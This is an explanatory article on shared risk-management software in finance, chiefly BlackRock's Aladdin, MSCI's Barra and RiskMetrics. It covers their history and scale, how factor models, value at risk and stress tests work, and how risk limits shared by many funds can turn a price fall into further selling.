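# Shared risk-management software in finance and the quiet loss of human control

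## What risk platforms are and what is claimed about them

A risk platform is software that records an investment firm's positions, estimates how much they could lose, checks them against limits and often routes the firm's trades. The best-known example is Aladdin. BlackRock, the American company that manages more money than any other, built Aladdin for its own staff and now sells it to insurers, pension funds, banks and rival fund managers. Risk platforms help firms manage investments worth tens of trillions of dollars. For more than a decade, journalists, investors and some regulators have asked whether it is safe for so many firms to rely on so few suppliers. Critics fear that firms that measure risk with the same models will buy and sell alike. They also fear a quiet loss of control, in which people at those firms slowly lose the ability to question the models or do without them, with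 no single event to mark the decline.

### The firms and the figures they watch

An asset manager invests other people's money for a fee. An insurer collects premiums and invests the money until it has to pay claims. A pension fund invests contributions to pay its members when they retire, often decades later. These firms may hold thousands of stocks, bonds and other securities, more than any one person can follow. A large loss could leave an insurer unable to pay claims or a pension fund unable to pay pensions. It could also break the agreement an asset manager has usually made with its clients about how much risk to take. Each firm therefore wants to know every day how much it could lose, and on which holdings.

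Volatility, the simplest measure, is the usual size of the swings in an investment's return. Suppose a fund earns 5 per cent a year on average with a volatility of 10 per cent. If its returns follow a bell curve, they will be between minus 5 and plus 15 per cent in about two years out of three.

Value at risk, or VaR, is the loss a portfolio should have only a small, stated probability of exceeding over a given period. A one-day VaR of $1 million at the 99 per cent level means the portfolio should lose more than $1 million on about one trading day in a hundred, or two or three days a year. VaR does not limit how large the loss could be on those days.

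Leverage means investing borrowed money in addition to your own. A fund with $20 of its own and $80 of loans holds $100 of assets, five times its own money. If the assets fall by 10 per cent, the fund loses half of its own money.

A risk limit is a ceiling on a risk figure. If the limit on one-day VaR is $1.2 million and the figure rises to $1.5 million, the portfolio manager must cut the position or obtain a waiver. BlackRock's *Form 10-K* for 2025, its annual filing to the US securities regulator, describes such limits for the company's cash funds. A credit committee sets the limits, including how much the funds may have at stake with one borrower. When daily reports show a breach, the manager adjusts the portfolio or seeks a temporary waiver from a credit research team independent of the managers. BlackRock describes these waivers as infrequent.

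All of these figures except leverage depend on a risk model, the statistical rules a platform uses to estimate how much a portfolio could lose. People choose those rules, and different rules produce different estimates for the same holdings.

### From a bond ledger to a product

BlackRock's founder, Larry Fink, had run the mortgage department of the investment bank First Boston, where he lost $100 million in 1986 after misjudging a fall in interest rates. According to *BlackRock's black box*, a 2020 Financial Times investigation by Henderson and Walker, the loss convinced Fink of the need for a tool to assess risk. BlackRock opened in 1988 and soon built a basic ledger to keep track of its bonds. That ledger grew into Aladdin, whose name is an acronym of "asset, liability, debt and derivative investment network".

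In *Meet Aladdin, the computer “more powerful than traditional politics”* (Dunn, 2018), Jody Kochansky, who joined BlackRock in 1992 and later helped run Aladdin, recalls coming in at 6.30 each morning in the winter of 1993 to compare the day's printed risk report with the previous day's, page by page. The team put the data into a database and had the computer make the comparison. Large securities dealers had used mainframes to study risk since the 1980s, but BlackRock used cheap workstations and covered everything its managers owned. It then turned the system into a platform by joining the risk calculations to the record of holdings, because knowing how risky a bond is has little use without knowing how much of it the firm owns.

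The first big outside job came in 1994, when General Electric wanted to get rid of Kidder Peabody, a brokerage it owned, but did not know how to price the brokerage's mortgage securities. Dealers offered much less than General Electric had expected. Kochansky's team modelled the whole portfolio in three nights without sleep, and BlackRock took it over to sell gradually. According to *Looking Forward*, a page of company history by BlackRock, other institutions had begun asking for the risk reports that BlackRock's own managers received. BlackRock started to sell these reports as the "Green Package", named after the colour of the paper, and in 2000 it offered Aladdin itself as a product.

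The financial crisis of 2008 made the system's reputation. Governments needed to know what the mortgage securities at the centre of the panic were worth, but investment banks that traded them had a conflict of interest. BlackRock did not trade on its own account and already had the models. Institutional Investor's *Can Anyone Bury BlackRock* recounts that the Federal Reserve Bank of New York chose it to manage $30 billion of assets from Bear Stearns, a failed investment bank. Henderson and Walker put BlackRock's income from its US government contracts in the crisis at tens of millions of dollars, and note that officials awarded most of them without a tender. The commercial gain came later, when investors whose own risk estimates had just failed looked for better ones.

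### The rivals

Aladdin's competitors vary in what they sell. MSCI, an American analytics company, mainly supplies models. Its Barra models relate the returns of many securities to a few common influences, and its RiskMetrics line grew out of the methods for calculating VaR that the bank J.P. Morgan published in the 1990s. Bloomberg, best known for its data terminals, sells portfolio and risk analysis alongside its market data.

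Charles River and SimCorp compete with Aladdin as platforms on which a firm keeps its records and manages its orders. State Street, another giant American fund manager, bought Charles River for $2.6 billion in 2018. SimCorp is a Copenhagen company whose customers included the World Bank and the investment arms of the insurer Axa and the bank UBS when Henderson and Walker wrote. The German exchange operator Deutsche Börse bought SimCorp in 2023 and combined it with Axioma, a maker of risk models, according to Wikipedia's *Aladdin (BlackRock)*.

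Models and platforms are partly separate products, so the number of platforms is a poor guide to how many different models investors use. Two firms on rival platforms may get their risk figures from the same model supplier.

### How large Aladdin is

BlackRock has seldom published the total value of the assets managed on Aladdin. In December 2013 The Economist's *The rise of BlackRock* put it at $15 trillion, about 7 per cent of the world's shares, bonds and loans. BlackRock managed $4.1 trillion of that, and other firms managed the rest. The company gave a figure of $20 trillion in February 2017, then stopped publishing the total. A former employee told Henderson and Walker that the enormous sums had attracted too much bad publicity.

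The two reporters therefore made their own count in 2020, using first-hand accounts and public documents that they verified with the companies. They counted $21.6 trillion, equal to a tenth of the world's stocks and bonds, from only a third of Aladdin's 240 clients. The users included Vanguard and State Street's fund arm, the two largest fund managers after BlackRock, as well as five of the ten largest insurers and Japan's government pension fund. Apple, Microsoft and Google's parent company Alphabet used Aladdin to manage their cash.

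BlackRock's latest figure is $25 trillion. It comes from a Q&A attached to a December 2025 press release, which Zawya published in full as *BlackRock partners with AWS to deliver Aladdin on secure, scalable cloud infrastructure*.

These totals probably count different things, so they do not form a consistent series. Dunn's $20 trillion for 2018 included $6.3 trillion that BlackRock managed itself, which left nearly $14 trillion for outside clients. By the end of 2025 BlackRock was managing $14.0 trillion. If its $25 trillion total was calculated the same way, outside clients' assets on Aladdin had shrunk to about $11 trillion, which is hard to believe because markets rose strongly over those years and BlackRock kept announcing new customers. BlackRock also told the Financial Times in 2020 that total assets do not reflect how clients use the system. Client numbers have the same problem. The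 2020 figure was 240 clients, while Fortune (2023) gives more than 1,000 "clients and organizations", with 130,000 users in 70 countries.

Revenue is a more reliable measure. According to BlackRock's annual filing, its technology and subscription business took in $2.0 billion in 2025, most of it from Aladdin. That was 24 per cent more than the year before, partly because BlackRock had bought Preqin, a data company, but only about 8 per cent of BlackRock's total revenue. Markets Media's *BlackRock Pushes Aladdin* (2017) reported Fink's prediction that technology would supply 30 per cent within five years. According to the same annual filing, most of the positions on Aladdin are in bonds, which matters for any claim about markets as a whole.

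"Assets on the platform" is best read as a rough upper bound on the money whose managers might see an Aladdin figure before they act. None of the trillion-dollar totals measures money that the software controls. BlackRock makes the investment decisions for the assets it manages, which had grown to $15.3 trillion by the middle of 2026, according to Almazora (2026), in *BlackRock's rides to record $15.3 trillion in assets on ETF and alternatives*. Much of that money follows a published index, and a risk model has little effect on what such a fund buys. The $15.3 trillion excludes assets for which BlackRock provides only risk management, where the clients' own managers decide what to buy. A headline platform total doesn't distinguish between a client that runs its entire trading day through Aladdin and one that only takes a risk report. It could also count a bond twice, if a pension fund owns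 it, an asset manager looks after it and both are customers.

### The careful claim and the popular one

The Economist made an early, cautious version of the criticism. It wrote that some 17,000 traders at banks, insurers, state investment funds and elsewhere relied in part on BlackRock's models, and so saw the world in the same way. Markets work well, it argued, when many people reach different conclusions about what a thing is worth. Aladdin only advised its users, but it "inevitably frames how they think of market risk". The magazine compared this to the period before 2008, when too many investors trusted credit-rating agencies that had rated packages of American mortgages as safe.

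Henderson and Walker restated the worry in 2020 and added another. If the managers of a large share of the world's assets respond to the same warnings, trillions of dollars could move the same way after a shock such as a pandemic or a war. Economists call this herding, which means trading in the same direction as others, either by imitation or because of shared information, rules or models. The critics also said that the more managers rely on Aladdin to judge risk, the less responsible they become for their own decisions. In January 2020, the $58 billion pension fund for Los Angeles County's employees cited "groupthink" as one reason for declining Aladdin's risk tools.

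In 2020, the careful claim was that shared risk software could lead investors to act alike and also weaken oversight. Neither The Economist nor the Financial Times reporters cited a case in which Aladdin's users sold together because of an Aladdin figure. The Economist even doubted that the danger to the system was serious, because the more money follows BlackRock's view, the more there is to gain from betting against it. That reassurance holds only if enough investors have the cash to buy while others sell, and their own risk limits allow it.

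A separate worry is that the software itself could fail. The Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates British financial firms, warned in January 2020 that the failure of a large portfolio and risk system "could cause serious consumer harm". A cyber attack or a bad line of code could cause such a failure even if every client used a different model.

Popular accounts go much further and present Aladdin as a machine that runs the markets. An article from the Obama years, *This Asset Software Has More Power Than the U.S. Government*, called the software "ultimately responsible" for 7 per cent of the world's financial wealth. The filmmaker Adam Curtis described it as in some respects more powerful than traditional politics. Dunn's own article slips into the same exaggeration when it refers to "how much money Aladdin manages", though it explains a few lines later that for most of that money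 Aladdin supplies risk analysis to the people who manage it. *BlackRock's Aladdin*, in the trade publication WatersTechnology, responded at the time to Curtis and to a similar piece on the blog Gawker. It granted that a platform whose design encouraged groupthink would probably be dangerous, but argued that market share and computing power alone did not prove that Aladdin was one. That criticism is fair, because the popular accounts treat the number of Aladdin's customers as a measure of its control.

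### BlackRock's reply

BlackRock generally answers that the software supports portfolio managers and does not replace them. Rob Goldstein, its chief operating officer, told the Financial Times the same and added that clients have many other critical systems and rival suppliers to choose from. In Financial Advisor's *BlackRock woos wealth managers with risk X-ray tool*, Goldstein compared Aladdin to a car dashboard, which each customer uses in its own way. Kochansky gave the most detailed defence, telling Dunn that Aladdin describes what is in a portfolio and does not recommend what to buy. Kochansky said each large client runs a separate copy with its own data and adjusts the models to its own view of markets and risk, and that MSCI and Bloomberg also sell models, perhaps with more influence in total.

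The reply answers the popular version of the claim but is weaker against the careful one. Separate copies keep clients' data apart, but they do not make the models in them different. The freedom to adjust a model matters only to the extent that clients use it, and the number who change the default settings is not public. Firms can choose between competing suppliers, but Kochansky also said that Aladdin's models are based on historical data and that many other providers build theirs the same way. Models fitted to the same history may well give similar results, whoever sells them. A dashboard also influences driving, since most drivers would speed if every car's speedometer read ten per cent low.

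Some critics have interests of their own. Klaus Holse, who told Financial Advisor that if BlackRock fails "then everyone fails", ran SimCorp, which competed with BlackRock for customers. Yves Perrier, the head of the French fund manager Amundi, objected chiefly to depending on a competitor, and his firm took the Italian fund house Pioneer off Aladdin after buying it. Their criticism may still be right, but these interests are a reason to look for evidence beyond what either side says.

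### Four questions

Whether reliance on a shared system amounts to a loss of human control depends less on the system's size than on what the people around it can still do. Four questions help assess this for Aladdin and any other shared system.

Someone at the firm that uses the system, not just the supplier's engineers, has to understand it well enough to explain why a risk figure changed overnight and to recognise when the figure is wrong.

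An override is a human decision to act against a model's output. The credit research team that grants waivers for BlackRock's cash funds has formal authority to do this. In practice, overriding a model also takes time, information and a willingness to bear the blame if the model turns out to have been right.

Aladdin's users could switch to a rival product, but Henderson and Walker found that moving on or off Aladdin can take years, which is too slow to help in a crisis.

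The legal notice on BlackRock's *The most important shift in investing since the computer is here* (2026), a page promoting Aladdin, gives users "sole responsibility and liability" for investment decisions related to the software's calculations. The critics of 2020 described clients who had come to feel less responsible for their decisions because Aladdin was measuring the risk. If they were right, BlackRock has disclaimed responsibility for judgements its models shape and left it with clients who no longer do the judging themselves.

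## How a platform turns holdings into risk figures, limits and trades

A risk platform goes from a list of holdings to an order to trade through a series of calculations. Several of these depend on a number or rule that someone has to choose, sometimes the supplier and sometimes the client. The example of a fund with $50 million in each of two stocks, A and B, shows where these choices arise and how much they change the result.

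BlackRock publishes an outline of Aladdin's risk model but keeps parts of it secret. MSCI describes its Barra models far more fully, so they are the better guide to how such models calculate risk.

### Loading the data

The platform first loads the fund's positions, the latest prices and a history of past returns. Menchero, Orr and Wang (2011), in *The Barra US Equity Model (USE4)*, call data preparation the most difficult and time-consuming part of building such a model. USE4 removes values so extreme that they may be errors, and trims genuine but very large values to three standard deviations from the average (volatility is the standard deviation of returns). When a company's data are missing, the model estimates its sensitivities from those of similar companies. MSCI sets all these rules, so its clients start from data it has already cleaned.

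Some holdings have no market price to load. A private equity fund buys whole companies whose shares do not trade on an exchange, so nobody can observe their daily price changes, and the supplier has to use a stand-in, or proxy. BlackRock's *U.S. Corporate Pension Peer Study* (2025), which covers 500 company pension plans, uses proxies that BlackRock built for private equity, infrastructure and property. It assigns private equity an expected volatility of 32.1 per cent a year, against 18 per cent for US shares. A less volatile proxy would have made the same pension plans look safer.

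### From sensitivities to volatility

A factor model explains many assets' returns by a few common influences, called factors, plus a part specific to each asset. USE4's factors include the US market as a whole, 60 industries, and "styles" such as company size. In symbols, the return on stock n is

rₙ = Σₖ Xₙₖ fₖ + uₙ

where fₖ is the return on factor k, Xₙₖ is the stock's sensitivity to that factor, and uₙ is the stock's specific return.

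Without factors, a model would have to estimate how every stock moves with every other stock. For 2,000 stocks, as Menchero and colleagues point out, that means estimating more than two million numbers. If there are fewer days of history than stocks, it will also be possible to build portfolios that appear to have no risk. With 60 factors, the model needs fewer than 2,000 numbers to describe how the factors move together.

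To get the risk of a whole portfolio, the platform averages the stocks' sensitivities, weighting each stock by its share wₙ of the portfolio. This gives the portfolio's own sensitivity xₖ to each factor. The variance of the portfolio's return, which is its volatility squared, is then

σ² = Σₖ Σₗ xₖ Fₖₗ xₗ + Σₙ wₙ² sₙ²

Here Fₖₗ is the covariance of factors k and l, which combines their volatilities with how closely they move together, and sₙ is the volatility of stock n's specific return.

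The example of stocks A and B needs only one factor, the overall market, which has a volatility of 1 per cent a day. Stock A has a sensitivity of 1.2, so it tends to rise or fall by 1.2 per cent when the market rises or falls by 1 per cent. Stock B has a sensitivity of 0.8. Each stock also has a specific volatility of 1 per cent a day.

- The portfolio's sensitivity is 0.5 × 1.2 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 1.0, so the market contributes 1.0² × 1² = 1.0 to the variance.
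- The specific parts contribute 0.5² × 1² + 0.5² × 1² = 0.5.
- The total is 1.5, and its square root is a volatility of about 1.22 per cent a day.

The specific parts add so little because the formula treats them as unrelated, so a bad day for A is often an ordinary day for B. This assumption holds only if the factors capture everything the stocks have in common. Suppose A and B both depend on the same chip factory and no factor covers this. If their specific returns have a correlation of 0.5, where 1 means they move in lockstep, the portfolio's true volatility is 1.32 per cent, but the model still shows 1.22 per cent.

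The supplier's choice of factors therefore matters. Menchero and colleagues look for factors that explain returns over long periods, make sense to investors and don't duplicate one another. They also want stocks' sensitivities to each factor to stay fairly steady. If the correlation between one month's sensitivities and the next month's is below 0.80, they consider the factor too unstable to use.

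BlackRock goes into much finer detail across more kinds of asset. Its *Scenario Tester Methodology* gives the number of factors as more than 2,200, while its 2026 product page for Aladdin Risk gives 5,000. BlackRock sets a stock's sensitivity to many of these factors by ranking it against all other stocks, for instance on its price relative to the company's book value.

### Three ways to estimate VaR

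If returns follow a bell curve with an average close to zero, which is reasonable for a single day, VaR takes one more multiplication:

VaR = z × σ × V

V is the portfolio's value, and z depends on the chosen probability. For 99 per cent, z is about 2.33, so the fund's one-day VaR is 2.33 × 1.22 per cent × $100 million, or about $2.85 million.

RiskMetrics made this approach famous. In *Return to RiskMetrics*, Mina and Xiao (2001) reduce the model to two assumptions: that returns on the factors follow a bell curve, and that the best estimate of volatility is an average of past returns that gives recent days more weight. They complain that people equate VaR with RiskMetrics. VaR is a way of stating risk, and a model that contradicts both assumptions can still produce a VaR figure.

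Historical simulation uses actual past returns instead of a bell curve. The platform takes the returns of A and B on each of, say, the last 500 trading days, applies them to today's holdings and ranks the results. The fifth-largest loss marks the worst 1 per cent. This method captures any extreme days in the period, but the result depends on only a few of them. Suppose the fifth-largest loss is $3.1 million and the sixth-largest is $2.7 million. Once the largest loss is more than 500 days old, it drops out. If the newest day is quiet, VaR then falls overnight from $3.1 million to $2.7 million, though the fund's holdings have not changed. GlobalCapital's *Computing VaR Using Exponentially Weighted Historical Simulation* describes a variant that gives older days less weight, so that they fade out gradually at a rate the user must choose.

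In Monte Carlo simulation, the computer draws thousands of random sets of factor and specific returns from an assumed distribution, each representing a hypothetical day. It revalues the portfolio for each draw and finds the loss that only 1 per cent of the draws exceed. For A and B, with the same bell-curve assumptions, this would take much longer than the formula and give almost exactly the same result, $2.85 million. It is more useful for a portfolio with options, contracts whose value does not change in proportion to the price of the underlying stock. Mina and Xiao describe the formula as simpler and less burdensome to run than Monte Carlo, but more approximate.

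### How much history to use

All three methods rely on past data, so someone has to decide how much weight to give older observations. Many models use a half-life, the number of days after which an observation has half the weight of today's. MSCI sells USE4 in two versions with identical factors and sensitivities. The short-term version estimates factor volatility with a half-life of 84 trading days, and the long-term version uses 252, about a year.

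Suppose the market factor had a volatility of 1 per cent a day for many years, but for the past month (21 trading days) it has been 2 per cent. The specific volatilities have not changed. The fund's VaR now depends heavily on the weighting:

| Weighting of past days | Weight on the last month | Estimated factor volatility | 99% one-day VaR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten years, all days equal | 0.8% | 1.01% | $2.87m |
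| Half-life of 252 days | 5.6% | 1.08% | $3.00m |
| One year, all days equal | 8.3% | 1.12% | $3.08m |
| Half-life of 84 days | 15.9% | 1.22% | $3.27m |
| Half-life of 21 days | 50% | 1.58% | $4.03m |
| Last month only | 100% | 2.00% | $4.93m |

The bottom row is right, and the others too low, if the turbulence lasts, but it is far too high if the turbulence ends tomorrow. According to Menchero and colleagues, a short half-life generally improves the forecast but makes it less stable, and a half-life that is too short makes the estimate mostly noise. They offer the long-term version to investors who will accept some loss of accuracy for steadier figures. USE4 also has an adjustment that responds when many factors become volatile together, so its real forecasts would probably rise faster than those in the table.

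MSCI fixes the half-lives, and the client picks a version. BlackRock also uses the Aladdin model with different lengths of history. The Scenario Tester uses ten years, while the pension study uses 279 monthly observations (more than 23 years) with a setting called "Monthly Constant Weighted". Two users of Aladdin's risk model can therefore see estimates based on different periods.

### What stress tests add

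VaR doesn't show how large the worst losses could be, so platforms also run stress tests. A stress test estimates the loss from a given event, regardless of how likely that event is. If the market falls by 10 per cent in a day, A should lose 12 per cent and B 8 per cent. The fund would lose $10 million, three and a half times its VaR. On a bell curve with a volatility of 1 per cent, such a fall would practically never happen, but US shares fell by about a fifth on 19 October 1987.

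Mina and Xiao call historical simulation and stress tests "necessary complements" to their standard model. The stress tests they describe include replays of past crises and scenarios the user makes up. In a simple made-up scenario, the user changes one factor and leaves the rest alone, while in a predictive one, the model uses past correlations to estimate how the other factors would respond to the change.

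BlackRock's Scenario Tester uses the predictive method. In BlackRock's illustration, a portfolio would lose 5 per cent if the S&P 500, the main index of large US companies, fell by 15 per cent. The prediction error is 2 percentage points, so in 95 per cent of such cases the loss should be between 3 and 7 per cent. The tool estimates its correlations from the same ten years as its volatilities. If two markets moved independently in that decade, the test will show a crash in one doing little damage to the other, even if both would fall in a real panic.

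BlackRock also sets the size of each shock, at roughly one standard deviation of the factor's yearly moves over the past ten years. If those moves follow a bell curve, a fall at least that large should happen in about one year in six, so these preset tests show the effects of a bad year rather than a disaster.

Clients of the full Aladdin platform have more freedom. They can combine past events with forward-looking scenarios and test a trade before making it. BlackRock's *How sustained market volatility is reshaping risk workflows* urges clients to look forward instead of re-running old crises. The result then depends on how much detail the client has given about its holdings. BlackRock's *How Aladdin clients are responding to sustained market volatility* gives the example of private credit funds, which lend directly to companies. One fund could have half its money in loans to software firms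 and another none, so a slump in software would affect them very differently. A model that classifies both only as "private credit" won't show this difference.

### Limits, client rules and orders

So far the software has only described the portfolio, but it starts to constrain the manager when it compares the risk figures with limits. The client firm sets these limits, often through a risk committee. An asset manager must also obey its customers' mandates, the agreements that state what it may buy for them.

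Suppose the fund has a VaR limit of $3.2 million and a mandate that allows no more than 60 per cent in one company. In calm conditions, with VaR at $2.85 million, the manager wants to move $20 million from B to A. The platform calculates that VaR would rise to $3.07 million, which is within the limit, but A would make up 70 per cent of the fund, so the order fails because it would breach the mandate. The manager then tries $10 million. VaR would be $2.94 million and A would make up exactly 60 per cent, so the order passes.

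Tom Driscoll of Charles River told Markets Media that an order typically goes through a compliance check like this before it reaches the trading desk, and that some of the guidelines may involve risk measures. The order can then go to market without leaving the software. Aladdin connects to electronic marketplaces such as Tradeweb, according to BlackRock's *Our partners*. In September 2026 Adroit, a maker of trading software, announced a partnership that lets clients it shares with Aladdin use Adroit's tools within the platform, according to a press release on BlackRock's website (2026).

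A fund can also break its limit without trading. After the turbulent month in the table, the manager who uses the 84-day half-life sees a VaR of $3.27 million, above the $3.2 million limit. A manager with the same stocks and limit who uses the 252-day half-life sees $3.00 million and doesn't need to sell. To get back to the limit, the first manager would have to sell about $2.2 million of stock, in equal amounts of A and B, and hold the cash. When many funds must do this at once, their sales can push prices down further.

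The alternative is a waiver, which people at the client firm decide whether to grant. Aladdin's Risk Radar tool monitors thresholds, automatically escalates problems within the firm and keeps a record that auditors can check. It can therefore ensure that a breach reaches someone with the authority to grant a waiver.

Platforms can also suggest trades. Financial Advisor describes a function in Aladdin that rebalances thousands of investments with one click to match a market index or the client's own benchmark. More elaborate tools called optimisers search for the portfolio with the least risk for a given expected return. The client chooses the goal and the constraints, but the supplier's model determines what counts as low risk.

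An optimiser gives the model's small errors more influence than they have when a person picks the stocks. It tends to select combinations that looked safe in past data, including some that looked safe by luck. Menchero and colleagues tested 100 optimised portfolios on data from 1995 to 2011 and found that the uncorrected model had underestimated the risk of every one. MSCI built a correction into USE4, so clients do not have to discover the problem themselves, but they have to trust that the correction is the right size.

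### What users share and what they set themselves

Critics of risk platforms fear a model monoculture, in which many decision-makers rely on the same model or close copies of it. How far this fear applies depends on which parts of the process all users share. Glasserman (1999), in teaching notes for Columbia Business School, shows which parts are shared in RiskMetrics. The supplier estimates volatilities and correlations for hundreds of prices and interest rates, and a simple formula combines these estimates with the holdings in a particular portfolio.

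Barra divides the work similarly. According to MSCI's *The Barra Integrated Model*, even clients who want to run the calculations on their own systems can get the factor returns, asset sensitivities and factor covariances from MSCI as data files. MSCI's *Barra Global Equity Model GEM3* covers 72,500 assets, and its estimates are updated daily. When MSCI raises its estimate of a factor's volatility, everyone using that version of the model gets the higher figure.

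A shared method can also spread well beyond the customers of one platform. J.P. Morgan published RiskMetrics in 1994 as a fifty-page document with free data on roughly twenty markets. By 2001, according to Mina and Xiao, its makers had distributed about 100,000 printed copies of its editions, and people were downloading the data more than 6,000 times a month. Publication let outsiders look for the method's faults, but it also made it easy for firms that had never bought anything from J.P. Morgan to measure risk the same way.

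Clients supply the holdings, limits and mandates, usually choose which scenarios matter to them, and can reject a figure. When the Oregon State Treasury, which invests the state's public pension money, planned its use of Aladdin, it noted that all models "simplify and sacrifice accuracy but some can be useful". Its staff wanted the factor model as a different perspective on their investments. Sharing a model is less risky for a client that uses it this way.

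Some parts fall between the two, and the client can change them if it has the skill and the staff. Aladdin Studio, a set of programming tools, gives clients direct access to data, models and analytics so they can build their own applications. BlackRock can also make changes. In its legal notice for Aladdin, it reserves the right to modify or discontinue any function the notice describes without telling users in advance, though a large client may have a contract with stronger protections.

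The market factor accounts for a larger share of the variance when a portfolio holds more stocks. In the two-stock fund, its share is two-thirds. If the fund instead spreads the same $100 million equally over 100 stocks, with an average sensitivity of 1 and the same specific volatility, the specific parts almost cancel out and the factor accounts for 99 per cent of the variance. VaR is then $2.34 million.

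If the supplier doubles its estimate of factor volatility from 1 to 2 per cent, the two-stock fund's VaR rises by 73 per cent, to $4.93 million. The 100-stock fund's VaR almost exactly doubles, to $4.66 million. Insurers and pension funds usually hold hundreds or thousands of securities, so when they use the same model, their risk figures will tend to rise together, even if they own different stocks. Their responses still depend on their own limits. The 100-stock fund has to sell or ask for a waiver if its limit is $3 million, but it can wait if its limit is $5 million.

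## How risk limits can turn a price fall into further selling

A fund that breaks its risk limit and gets no waiver has to sell, and its sale pushes the price down a little further. Every other fund holding the same asset then loses money, and its volatility estimate rises. If that pushes some of them over their own limits, they have to sell too. Economists call this endogenous risk, meaning risk that comes from market participants' own reactions rather than from an outside event such as a war.

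### When reactions add up instead of cancelling out

Danielsson and Shin (2002), in *Endogenous Risk*, explain the idea with London's Millennium footbridge. When it opened on 10 June 2000, thousands of people crowded onto it, and it swayed so violently that some clung to the rails. The bridge could easily carry their weight, but its engineers had not allowed for how people would react once it moved. Each walker pushes slightly sideways with every step, and in a crowd these pushes normally cancel out. When the bridge moved, everyone adjusted their stance at the same moment, which moved it further. The engineers later found that the sway grew only slightly as the crowd rose to 156 people, but sharply when ten more stepped on.

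Danielsson and Shin write that endogenous risk arises when people react to their surroundings and their reactions change those surroundings. Financial markets always meet both conditions to some degree. In calm periods, investors disagree and their trades largely offset one another, so treating price moves as if they came from outside the market does little harm. That assumption becomes harmful when many investors hold similar positions and have similar reasons to sell.

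Stephen Morris and Hyun Song Shin had made a related argument in the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Review* (1999). Standard risk models treat markets as roulette, where a player can learn the odds from past spins because nobody's bet affects where the ball lands. But market prices depend on what other traders do, just as the result in poker depends on the other players. None of the VaR methods in the previous section account for what other funds will do when prices fall.

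Morris and Shin put this into a simple formula:

price = θ − λs

Here θ is the value that outside news alone would give the asset, s is the share of traders who sell, and λ measures how far their selling lowers the price. Each trader sells if its own estimate of θ drops below a threshold. Since the traders have nearly the same information, they cross the threshold at nearly the same time, and s jumps from almost zero to almost one. Small and very large falls are then both fairly common, while medium-sized ones are rare, so a trader who has seen only small falls has no warning of the large ones.

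This pattern appeared in the currency market in October 1998. Hedge funds and banks had borrowed yen cheaply to buy dollar assets, and when the dollar weakened, they rushed to buy the yen back. The dollar fell from 131 to 112 yen in two days.

The traders in that formula choose to sell, but a risk limit can force them to. Persaud's *Sending the herd off the cliff edge* (2000) describes banks that own both Korean property and British technology shares, two largely unrelated assets. When bad news lowers the price of the technology shares, the banks exceed their limits on daily losses and sell some of both. The two prices then fall together, so the banks' models show higher correlation as well as higher volatility. This pushes other banks over their limits, including some with much smaller holdings. Persaud argues that such a limit protects the system when one or two banks use it but endangers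 it when they all do.

### The loop in numbers

Suppose ten funds each hold $100 million of the same asset, which has a volatility of 1 per cent a day. Each has a limit of $2.33 million on its one-day VaR at the 99 per cent level, so all ten start exactly at their limits. They update volatility every day with the same rule:

new variance = 0.94 × old variance + 0.06 × (latest return)²

The weight of 0.94 comes from J.P. Morgan's RiskMetrics and gives past returns a half-life of about 11 trading days. *Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (Kohli, 2026) still uses this weight in a simulation of AI investment advisers. With these figures, a fund may hold at most $100 million divided by the estimated volatility in per cent. Suppose also that every $100 million of sales lowers the price by 2 per cent.

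Bad news now cuts the price by 3.2 per cent. The new variance is 0.94 × 1² + 0.06 × 3.2² = 1.554, so the volatility is 1.25 per cent. Each fund's holding is now worth $96.8 million, but the limit allows only $80.2 million.

| Round | Price fall | Estimated volatility | Each fund's holding | Most it may hold | Sales by all ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (outside news) | 3.2% | 1.25% | $96.8m | $80.2m | $166m |
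| 2 (first sales) | 3.3% | 1.46% | $77.5m | $68.7m | $89m |
| 3 (second sales) | 1.8% | 1.48% | $67.4m | $67.7m | none |

The price ends 8.1 per cent down. The news caused 3.2 percentage points of the fall, and the funds' own selling caused the other 4.9. No fund made a mistake, and no model contained an arithmetic error. The selling stops in the third round because a fall of 1.8 per cent is not much larger than the volatility the funds had already estimated. Their estimate therefore hardly rises, while the fall itself reduces the value of their holdings to just below the limit.

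If only one of the ten funds follows the rule, it sells $16.6 million and the price falls by a further 0.3 per cent, for a total fall of 3.5 per cent. Its VaR is then $2.26 million, which is within the limit, so it does not need to sell again. If five funds follow the rule, the second round of sales is only about $2 million and the total fall is 4.9 per cent. Going from five funds to ten almost triples the fall caused by the selling, from 1.7 to 4.9 percentage points. In all three cases, each fund would see the same VaR on the morning of the bad news, because the calculation does not depend on how many others follow the rule.

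### What the formal models find

The example assumes how much sales move prices. A fuller model has to determine who buys and at what price. *The impact of risk regulation on price dynamics* (Danielsson, Shin and Zigrand, 2004) compared simulations of a whole market with and without a VaR limit. With the limit, prices were more volatile and, on average, lower. An earlier working paper, *Asset Price Dynamics with Value-at-Risk Constrained Traders*, also found that price slumps were deeper and lasted longer with such a limit.

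Danielsson, Shin and Zigrand (2013), in *Endogenous and Systemic Risk*, developed the argument in a model with two groups. Financial institutions seek the highest profit and do not mind risk, but their VaR may not exceed their capital, the owners' money that absorbs losses first. Passive investors, such as individuals and pension funds, buy more as the price falls. The model leaves out every other source of instability, so any amplification must come from the limit.

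An institution's largest permitted holding in such a model is

capital ÷ (z × volatility)

where z is the same multiplier as in the VaR formula. A price fall reduces the top of this fraction and increases the bottom. If an institution loses 10 per cent of its capital while volatility doubles, it has to cut its holding by 55 per cent.

When the institutions have plenty of capital, they buy from investors who want to sell, and volatility stays below the 40 per cent a year that outside news alone would cause. After heavy losses, they have to sell alongside everyone else, and volatility rises far above 40 per cent. Two unrelated assets also start to move together, much as in Persaud's example.

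Danielsson and colleagues chose the model's figures to roughly suit the daily returns of risky shares rather than estimating them from data. They report that almost any other choice would give curves of the same shape. The model is therefore good evidence of the effect's direction but not of its size.

Removing limits would not necessarily make markets safer, either. Using another model, Danielsson and Zigrand (2003), in *What happens when you regulate risk?*, found that risk-sensitive rules can reduce the danger to the whole system by restraining firms that would otherwise take too much risk. But the rules also make prices more volatile and more likely to move together, and assets harder to sell. Without a limit, the ten funds might have held $200 million each, perhaps with borrowed money. A firm in that position might not have to sell when prices first fell, but it might fail if they fell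 again.

### Borrowed money and margin calls

A firm that borrows to invest faces a limit set by others. Lenders and futures exchanges require margin, money or securities that protect them if the firm cannot pay. When prices move against the firm, the lender or exchange can demand more margin, and the firm must provide it quickly or lose the position.

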